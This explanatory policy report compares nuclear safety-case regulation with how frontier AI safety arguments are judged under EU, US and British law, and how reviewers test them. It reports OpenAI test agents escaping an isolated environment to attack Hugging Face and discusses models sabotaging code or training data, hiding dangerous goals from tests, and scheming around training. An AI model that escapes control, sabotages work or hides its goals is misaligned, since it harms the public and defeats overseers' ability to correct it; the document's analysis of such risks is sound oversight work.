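Testers could realistically check the claim for the computer, which needs about 4,600 failure-free trials at 99% confidence, but not the combined claim, which would need 46 million. Multiplying the two failure probabilities is also valid only if the systems fail independently. If a common cause disabled both on 1 in 100,000 demands, they would fail together about a hundred times as often as claimed. The safety case therefore relied on the secondary system being simple hardware that had little in common with the computer.

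The regulator was the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then part of the Health and Safety Executive. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament that the inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted a robust demonstration of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards. These are essentially the two parts of ONR's present test. The inspectorate also published its requirements for the software, so outsiders could see what it required.

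Fuel loading was also a strong hold point. Nuclear Electric planned to load fuel in December 1993, but the inspectorate would not allow this until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 November 1990 vol 181 c82W*, 1990). None of the prototype hardware then under test was to go into the reactor.

The inspectors had little British precedent, so they met regulators from the United States, Canada and France who had assessed similar systems. They also compared the design with international standards, but a minister said this was only one part of the assessment (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 December 1992 vol 216 cc141-2W*, 1992). Analysts examined the code with a tool called MALPAS. *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* (Modern Power Systems) reports that the engineering firm Atkins would use the same tool at Hinkley Point C, for what would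 be the largest formal proof yet completed with it.

Members of Parliament questioned the plan repeatedly. In June 1989, one asked whether it was advisable to rely solely on computers. The minister replied, in Hansard's *HC Deb 06 June 1989 vol 154 cc37-8W* (1989), that the primary system would protect against all faults and the non-computerised system against "the less unlikely faults". This answered only part of the objection, because on the minister's description the reactor would still rely on the computer alone for the rarest faults. For those faults, the safety argument also depended on their being rare.

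Sizewell B started up in 1995, so the inspectors must have been satisfied with the safety case by then. They had no measurement of the 1 in 10 million figure. The reliability required of the computer alone was modest enough to test, and the rest of the figure depended on their judgement that two very different systems would not fail together.

ONR still expects a simple hardware backup when a safety function needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 and a failure could release a lot of radioactivity. It may accept two different computer systems instead, after the kind of case-by-case analysis it uses when reliability data is missing. But ONR considers it an open question, despite significant research, whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent. This question also applies to the EPR reactor's control systems.

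### Applying these methods to AI

An inspector could apply much of the two-part test to a frontier AI developer by examining how it chose its training data, controlled changes and ran its tests, and by requiring an independent team to examine the finished model. ONR's rule about faults would be particularly useful if outside testers found many dangerous behaviours. The developer would have to find out what in the training had produced them and look for similar problems elsewhere, rather than just train the model to avoid those examples.

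Other parts of the test do not transfer well to AI. Nobody can write a complete and unambiguous specification for a system that is supposed to help with almost anything. An independent team can read a reactor's source code, but an AI model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, and reading them would reveal very little.

A developer can easily put 46,000 questions to a model automatically, but making those questions representative of real use is much harder. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability is specific to an environment, and that engineers had no way to apply a result from one environment to another. Reactor designers know roughly which faults their protection system will face, but AI developers learn how people use a new model mostly after releasing it, and the uses keep changing. The formula also requires separate demands that start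 from the same state, which an AI agent working on a task for days does not have.

A failure probability that is low enough for a reactor may be far too high for AI. If a reactor needs its protection system once a year, a system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 fails about once in 10,000 years. If an AI model receives a million dangerous requests a day, safeguards with the same failure probability let through 100 a day.

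Attackers make this worse. Even if each attempt has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a clever attacker will have better odds. The security approach therefore suits deliberate misuse better. A regulator could specify an attacker's skill, time and money, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards hold against such a person. The government would need to update this specification more often than every three years because attackers' tools change quickly.

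The security approach may also help with AI systems that misbehave. ONR considers insiders one of the most serious threats to the nuclear industry, because they have authorised access. An AI agent with access to a company's computers is in a similar position. But the government can base its description of human attackers on intelligence about real groups, and it has much less evidence about what a future model might attempt.

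Sizewell B also suggests that a regulator should limit how much it relies on any one safeguard and ask for a backup that works differently. A second AI model that monitors the first may be a poor backup if developers trained them on similar data, because both may miss the same things. A physical limit on what the system can reach is closer to Sizewell's simple hardware, but it would do little against some harms. For example, no backup can take back dangerous instructions once a model has given them to someone.

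ONR calls relevant good practice "less helpful for novel or unusual circumstances", so it would give an inspector little guidance on AI. The inspector would have to rely on case-by-case analysis, which includes a review of precedents, and frontier AI has few. A developer could cite its earlier models, but nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are, and a new model may have abilities that the old ones lacked. Even if we ignore this difference, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of only 6/7 that the next release is safe after five without a catastrophe. Five successes alone cannot show that the risk is much lower than one in seven, though few people would take that figure as a serious estimate.

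## Who judges safety arguments about frontier AI today?

In the European Union, Britain and the United States, a developer can release a frontier AI model without a regulator's consent. The developer judges its own safety argument. Some authorities can challenge that judgement later, and several US proposals would let them do so before release.

| Law or proposal | Who can overrule the developer | When | Power to stop a model |
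|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Mostly after release | Yes |
| California's AI law | A court, if the Attorney General sues | After a breach | None in the AI law itself |
| Britain (no AI law) | Nobody | Never | None |
| US Senate draft | Federal government | Before release | Yes, but its extent is undecided |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Before release | Yes, for catastrophic risks |

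### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are capable enough to harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. The developer must assess and mitigate the systemic risks, but the Act does not specify by how much, or what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

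A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing it is voluntary. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and one that doesn't follow it must show that it complies in another adequate way. British law treats approved codes of practice similarly.

Under the Code, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as tiers of dangerous capability. It must justify these criteria and may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. It can include probability estimates but doesn't have to. By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the release first, but it can ask whether the criteria were strict enough, as well as whether the model met them.

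The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it. If the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to add safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows these requests "where necessary and appropriate", so the Commission has wide discretion.

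Critics objected to this kind of wording before the Code was finished. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety and security section of the third draft. Its concern was less with the people drafting the Code than with the junior official who would decide, years later, what the word meant. Suppose a developer runs 100 copies of a model to see whether they can plan a small nuclear fusion device and order the parts, and six order the parts correctly. The draft did not settle whether the developer should pause training, or whether it should do so if 60 succeeded.

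The magazine feared that officials would demand long and frequent pauses, and blamed vague instructions to be "precautionary" for Britain's trouble in building nuclear power stations. But it noted that vague wording lets the EU enforce the rules leniently if the US government applies pressure. It conceded that more precise answers might have locked in the wrong rules, because nobody yet has good tools for regulating AI development. Under the final Code, the developer still proposes the criteria and the AI Office judges them.

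### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves officials much less to decide. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model it releases. The Attorney General can sue over a breach, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 sets no level of safety that developers must meet and gives no official the power to stop a release.

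A court applying SB 53 would therefore mostly ask whether the developer did what it had promised. This puts a developer with a strict framework at more legal risk than one with a weak framework, because it has promised more. The court would examine the safety argument more directly if the state accused a developer of making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 excuses such a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances", so a judge would have to look at the evidence behind it.

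The definition of catastrophic risk also requires judgement. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer is the first to decide which risks are foreseeable and material.

The case for this light approach is that AI changes too quickly for anyone to write good detailed rules yet, while doing nothing leaves society exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, government bodies check their claims, and legislators can use what they learn in later laws. Ziosi et al. expect such laws to follow and think California needs to strengthen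 its system for evaluating models. The state still has to settle how detailed companies' risk management frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This test applied to the model itself, and "unreasonable" would have given a court about as much discretion as "reasonably practicable" does in Britain. The Governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

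### Britain

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, although the Labour Party promised one in its 2024 manifesto. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. By October they had not used this power.

The government's AI Security Institute tests new models before and after release, so its staff see some of the evidence that an inspector would want. However, developers cooperate voluntarily. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute access to a model before release, or any action if the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. The institute can only try to persuade the company, whereas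 a nuclear inspector could recommend withholding consent.

The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Four of them concern the matters that a safety case regime would normally settle:

- Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- Nobody independently verifies the developers' safety claims.
- Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
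- Nobody has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee wants the government to close all ten gaps, including by creating a power to stop models. It also wants developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm. How strict that duty would be depends on how Parliament worded it, and an absolute duty would be stricter than ALARP.

The committee also says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. In the EU, by contrast, the developer makes the first proposal. If ministers set the level of acceptable risk, an inspector would only have to judge whether a model met it. That could still be very difficult if ministers expressed the level as a probability.

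A British power to stop models would have practical limits. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Some let anyone download their trained models, which the committee notes are hard to control after release.

The government has not committed to a new regulator. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quoted the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, as saying that senior officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act.

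On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave Parliament four principles to start an international discussion. One is that independent experts, perhaps working inside the AI companies, should check whether developers are managing the risks effectively. Another is that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham also reads from a letter that the AI Security Institute had just sent. The institute believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. An AI inspector would have to act on unquantified judgements like this one.

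Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If a company can decide what its evaluator publishes, outsiders have trouble checking the evaluator's conclusions.

### Proposals in the United States

The US government also relies on voluntary commitments. President Trump's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is only "morally binding" and, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, largely leaves the companies to police themselves.

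In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would go much further. They were John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised what Senate aides and others had told Reuters. The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This resembles the goal-setting duties in British safety law. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

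The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and the extent of the government's power was still under discussion. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. The draft would override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out another plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Enforcing the waiting period would take little judgment once someone had defined "much stronger", but deciding which training is too risky would take far more. David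 Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

Anthropic had already drafted its own bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to TechSpot, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

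The judge could block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. Both figures measure the size of the harm but not its probability, which is a more serious problem than where the cutoffs fall. TechSpot mocked the cutoffs because the judge could not block a model that could kill 49 people and do $999 million of damage, but any fixed threshold excludes cases just below it.

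Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. The expected damage is $100 million for the first model and $100 for the second. A judge would presumably block the first and allow the second, but couldn't use the bill's figures to decide where to draw the line between them. ONR's targets for fatal accidents avoid this problem by combining probability and severity.

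A word like "imminent" doesn't solve this problem either. SB 53 uses it to decide which incidents a developer must report within 24 hours, after something has already gone wrong. To call a catastrophe imminent before a release, a judge would have to decide how likely it was and how soon it might happen. People who had seen the same test results could reasonably disagree.

Anthropic's bill would also put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to make the case against a model, whereas in Britain an offshore operator has to make the case for safety. If the evidence were inconclusive, which is likely when nobody can measure the risk, the British operator would have to wait, but the AI developer could probably go ahead.

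Much would also depend on the evaluators, because their reports would start the process. The developer could pay them, provided this did not affect their independence. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, likes the general idea of independent evaluators but distrusts having developers pay them. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many poor mortgage-backed securities got top grades. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, with independent standards and long experience of how products fail.

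Lorica is generally sceptical of new AI regulation and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, but still doubts that a developer's own assessment is enough. Government agencies, however, will struggle to hire enough people who understand the models. Some proposals call for testing a model before its developer uses it to build the next one. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that the model was safe enough.

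### California's suit against OpenAI

A court may also have to judge a developer's safeguards after an accident, under laws that are not specific to AI. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack in July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet.

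Bonta relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. Neither requires the state to quantify the risk. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably, removed their usual safeguards for the tests, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and broke its own internal policies.

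OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company's steps since July include publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A British nuclear inspector would give little weight to the argument that other labs have identified the same problem.

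It is easier to argue that an accident was foreseeable after it has happened, when everyone knows which warning signs mattered. An inspector reviewing OpenAI's test environment in June would have seen the same signs among many others that led to no harm. The attack shows that these safeguards failed, but it provides much less evidence about the probability of an accident that kills thousands of people.

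Bonta also has a harder time getting information than a licensing authority would. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did admit to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A regulator that had to approve the tests could have withheld consent until it had the documents it wanted.

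The suit asks for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person misled, which could make the total much larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

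The orders Bonta is seeking could matter more than the money. They would require OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. The court has not yet ruled. If Bonta wins, a judge with nothing like ONR's assessment principles to work from will have to decide what safeguards OpenAI needs before it can test such models again.

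## How can a reviewer test an AI safety argument without a number?

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI model and argues that it cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. A reviewer can break this argument into steps and look for one that fails, without knowing the probability of a catastrophic attack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does this with an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks the skill to cause serious harm, from a template by Goemans and colleagues (2024). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, developers would find it hard to argue this about their strongest models, but could still argue it about weaker ones.

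Barrett and colleagues followed a method called Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety cases in general. The developer builds the argument, and then everyone involved searches for defeaters, specific doubts that would invalidate a step in the argument if true. If any doubts remain, someone has to accept them openly as residual risks.

### The claim

The developer's main claim is that releasing the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The template splits this into two claims, that the model would not make attackers more capable of conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

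The reviewer needs to know what "unacceptable" means. Barrett and colleagues suggest a definition such as a probability above X% of losing more than $Y billion, but they don't fill in X or Y.

AI companies mostly don't define the most risk they are willing to accept, known as their risk tolerance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and none stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but does not say how likely such harm would have to be for it to refuse to go ahead. xAI gives figures for misuse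 (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage) but does not define a tolerance for the risk of losing control of a model.

These scores cover what the companies wrote, and their private practice may be better. Most of the policies describe in words some outcomes the company wants to prevent. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. Still, a reviewer who relied on these documents would usually have to decide how much risk is acceptable before deciding whether a model exceeds that level.

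### The evidence and the inference

For conventional attacks, the evidence is that the model did no better than a "cybersecurity apprentice" on a set of test tasks about software vulnerabilities. A reviewer can check this fairly easily, for example by rerunning some of them.

The developer then has to argue from a low test score to the conclusion that real attackers would gain little from the model. Assurance 2.0 requires a written justification, called a side-claim, for each such step. Here the developer might write that the tasks resemble what attackers need help with, and that the testers got the best performance out of the model. Without the side-claim, the reviewer might check the score carefully and never notice these assumptions.

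The reviewer should also consider how much the evidence adds. One measure is the probability of the claim given the evidence, minus its probability beforehand:

P(C | E) − P(C).

If a reviewer was 90% sure that the model was harmless before the test and is 92% sure afterwards, most of that confidence came from something other than the test. A second piece of evidence adds most when it comes from a different kind of source. To detect new attacks, for instance, a developer could monitor criminal chat groups and also collect reports from companies' security teams. Using both is more useful if each picks up attacks that the other misses.

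### Defeaters

Defeaters come in three kinds, and the test of conventional attacks could face all of them:

- A **rebutting** defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An outside tester might use the model to break into a realistic computer network.
- An **undermining** defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. The developer's staff, under pressure to release the model, might have chosen tasks that it was bad at.
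- An **undercutting** defeater accepts the evidence but denies that the conclusion follows. A low average score might hide one type of attack at which the model is excellent.

Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer argues that it would react in time. In an example invented by Barrett and colleagues, monitoring detects any new type of attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five days, and it takes the model offline within one more day. The developer also argues that a new type of AI-enabled attack would not do more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, because no new type of attack has done so in the past.

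Barrett and colleagues raise two defeaters. Some past attacks went undetected for many weeks, so the one-day claim looks false. There is also evidence that managers under pressure to keep a system online do not follow the shutdown procedure, even if it worked in a drill.

A reviewer could find other weaknesses in the argument. The three periods add up to exactly seven days, so any delay between them breaks the argument. The historical record leaves out damage done before anyone detected the attack. An attacker who already has working malware no longer needs the model, so shutting the model down may achieve little. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the argument measures harm only in money.

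### The decision

Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it. The reviewer can then do one of three things:

- **Accept** the argument, if the developer has answered every significant defeater and only minor doubts remain.
- **Attach conditions**, if a specific change would answer a defeater. For the shutdown problem, Barrett and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could oversee the decision. The reviewer could also limit who may use the model, or require a new safety case once someone has substantially improved it.
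- **Reject** the argument, if a defeater breaks a necessary step and no practical condition would repair it.

The argument above should fail in its present form because the developer has no good answer to the record of undetected attacks. Barrett and colleagues think this defeater would quite likely stand, and treat it as minor only to demonstrate the rest of the method. The developer could reduce the model's ability to invent attacks, then collect new evidence and apply again.

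A reviewer with limited time also has to choose which doubts to investigate. Barrett and colleagues would start with any that threaten the logic of the argument or could force a major redesign. They rank the others by a score:

(probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort.

With the illustrative values, the doubt about detection scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38 and the doubt about shutdown scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85, so the reviewer examines detection first. The gains in confidence, 0.08 and 0.03, are too small to affect the ranking much. Barrett and colleagues advise checking how much the ranking changes under different weights.

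The most difficult decision is whether to accept a doubt that nobody can remove. Assurance 2.0 requires assessing how severe and how likely the resulting harm would be, but doesn't explain how. For a kind of attack that nobody has seen, the reviewer still needs the missing probability. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that society can withstand an attack whatever form it takes. That would help, but most of what makes society resilient is beyond one developer's control.

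At the end, the reviewer can sign what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement. In it, the reviewer explains why they think the judgement is sound, which doubts they explored, and what evidence would prove the judgement wrong.

### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how confident a reviewer should be in the argument, which is different from the risk itself. For example, if a forecaster's predictions of sunny days are right 19 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident in a forecast of sun.

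They took seven components of the argument about taking the model offline within seven days and gave each a made-up but plausible probability. If the components are independent and the argument needs all of them, the overall confidence is their product:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead:

0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5.

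Because the total exceeds 1, this method gives no confidence at all, although every component was more likely true than false.

The reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components to be 95% confident overall, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about how executives will behave in a crisis. A complete safety case would have many more components, and with 50 at 99.3% each, overall confidence would drop to about 70%.

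These methods can be too pessimistic. The same team and budget may support several components, so those components are not independent. A developer who splits one vague claim into ten careful ones may get a lower score for being more thorough. Simple multiplication also ignores that several different arguments for the same claim could raise confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the results only to compare versions of an argument, and Barrett and colleagues agree. In 19 interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

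The probabilities for the components usually come from expert judgement. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had stayed stable.

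On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than the site's own forecasts did. Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the original template. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, with 73% for the concern that attackers' own data could undermine the evaluation. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around its training. The answers varied by only a few percentage points over ten runs.

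Repeatable answers help a reviewer check a developer's work, but they can all be wrong in the same way. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, whatever roles they are given. Success on general forecasting questions is also weak evidence of skill at judging AI safety arguments. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to give these estimates for now, perhaps with help from AI. They think developers and regulators can more realistically aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks, and of what the developer has done about them, than for a trusted number.

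### What the reviewing body needs

To test a safety argument without a number, a reviewer has to be able to keep up with the developer. Buhl and colleagues say a reviewing body would ideally have expertise in both frontier AI and risk assessment, enough staff to study a case in depth, the power to demand information, and access to the model. It also has to store commercial secrets safely. A government may need to pay unusually high salaries to hire such people. When a company reviews its own safety cases, its safety team knows the models best but is less independent than, say, an ethics board.

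Buhl and colleagues suggest that a new reviewing body could start by giving advice and gain the power to make decisions later. Outside organisations could supply evidence, answer specific questions or review the whole case. Someone should also check the reviewing body, for example through regular audits. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to verify selected evidence, perhaps by reproducing a test, whereas Britain's offshore inspectors can accept a safety case without verifying it.

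Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" and left out much of the method. They mainly object that most AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, when the developer tests the finished model, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they base their safety argument mainly on the decisions they made throughout the design. In established practice, a company identifies hazards from the start, removes those it can, reduces the risk from the others, and keeps a record of what remains until it retires the system.

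A reviewer of the cyberattack argument could therefore ask what the developer did during training to limit the model's hacking skills, as well as how the model scored afterwards. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the original template for attaching evidence directly to its claim about new kinds of attack, without an argument connecting the two. The expanded version by Barrett and colleagues supplies some of that argument, which made the argument's weak points visible.

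The criticism is fair for much of the literature, although Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly cover the whole life of a system. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because an engineer can usually explain how a design choice makes a wing stronger, while an AI developer often learns what a training choice did only by testing the model.

Their use of ALARP is less convincing. They note that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the expected harm infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem because it lets a company stop when further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability justifies any finite cost, so the company could never stop. To apply ALARP, the reviewer would still have to put a finite value on the harm.

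### Bias and the opposing case

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that writing a safety case has bad "epistemic effects" on the people who write it, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Barrett and colleagues take seriously a similar worry that a developer's staff, because they set out to show that their model is safe, are more likely to choose tests it will pass and to read unclear results favourably.

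Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk, starting early in development. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to documents that a company writes at the end to justify a decision it has already made. This is reasonable in principle, but a company that has spent heavily on a model will want to release it even if it started the safety case early.

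Barrett and colleagues accept that the people who write a safety argument will be biased towards it, and they want others to be biased against it. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who argues for one side and relies on the prosecutor to argue for the other. The developer's team would first criticise its own work, then colleagues outside the team would look for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), and finally outsiders would do the same. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One participant partly credited the reviewers' mindset, because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

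Clymer and colleagues (2024) took this idea further. As Buhl and colleagues describe the proposal, a regulator could receive a safety case from the developer and a "risk case" from a third party arguing that the system is dangerous. For the cyberattack argument, the third party would try to show how an attacker could profit from the model. The regulator would not then have to think of every objection itself.

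Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of risk cases. They point out that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them, and that the people who first proposed them wanted to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They also note that Clymer and colleagues discussed the idea only briefly. A ministry's refusal to replace safety cases is weak evidence about whether using both would work. The larger practical difficulty is that the developer has the model, the test results and most of the experts, so a third party with a few weeks and limited access would probably write the weaker document even if the model were dangerous.

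### Verdicts on real models

Outside reviewers have already judged some safety arguments that give no number. In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in computer code or corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and did not give a probability.

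METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers asked whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning supported each claim, and whether they agreed with the claim overall. They called a problem "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim but did not affect the main conclusion, and "critical" if it made them significantly disagree with that conclusion. They found no critical problems. These were their verdicts on Anthropic's four general claims:

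| Anthropic's claim | Problems with the reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Minor | Agrees |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals | Minor | Agrees |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant | Agrees |

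The uncertainty about hidden goals makes the tests less reassuring. METR's reviewers thought the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios, and they knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. They also complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour would count against its claim. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey to show that the model could not do much on its own, and METR did not trust the survey to catch new dangerous abilities.

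Access affected METR's review. METR saw an unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions. Some answers removed objections, but one revealed methodological problems in an experiment on covert sabotage, which made METR slightly more worried about errors elsewhere.

METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The evidence again included a staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) also objected that AI could speed up AI research dangerously before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

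Both of METR's verdicts relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its verdict on sabotage if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A regulator that had to decide before release would not have had this evidence, and might reasonably have responded to the same report by refusing consent or attaching conditions. The research review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, as METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

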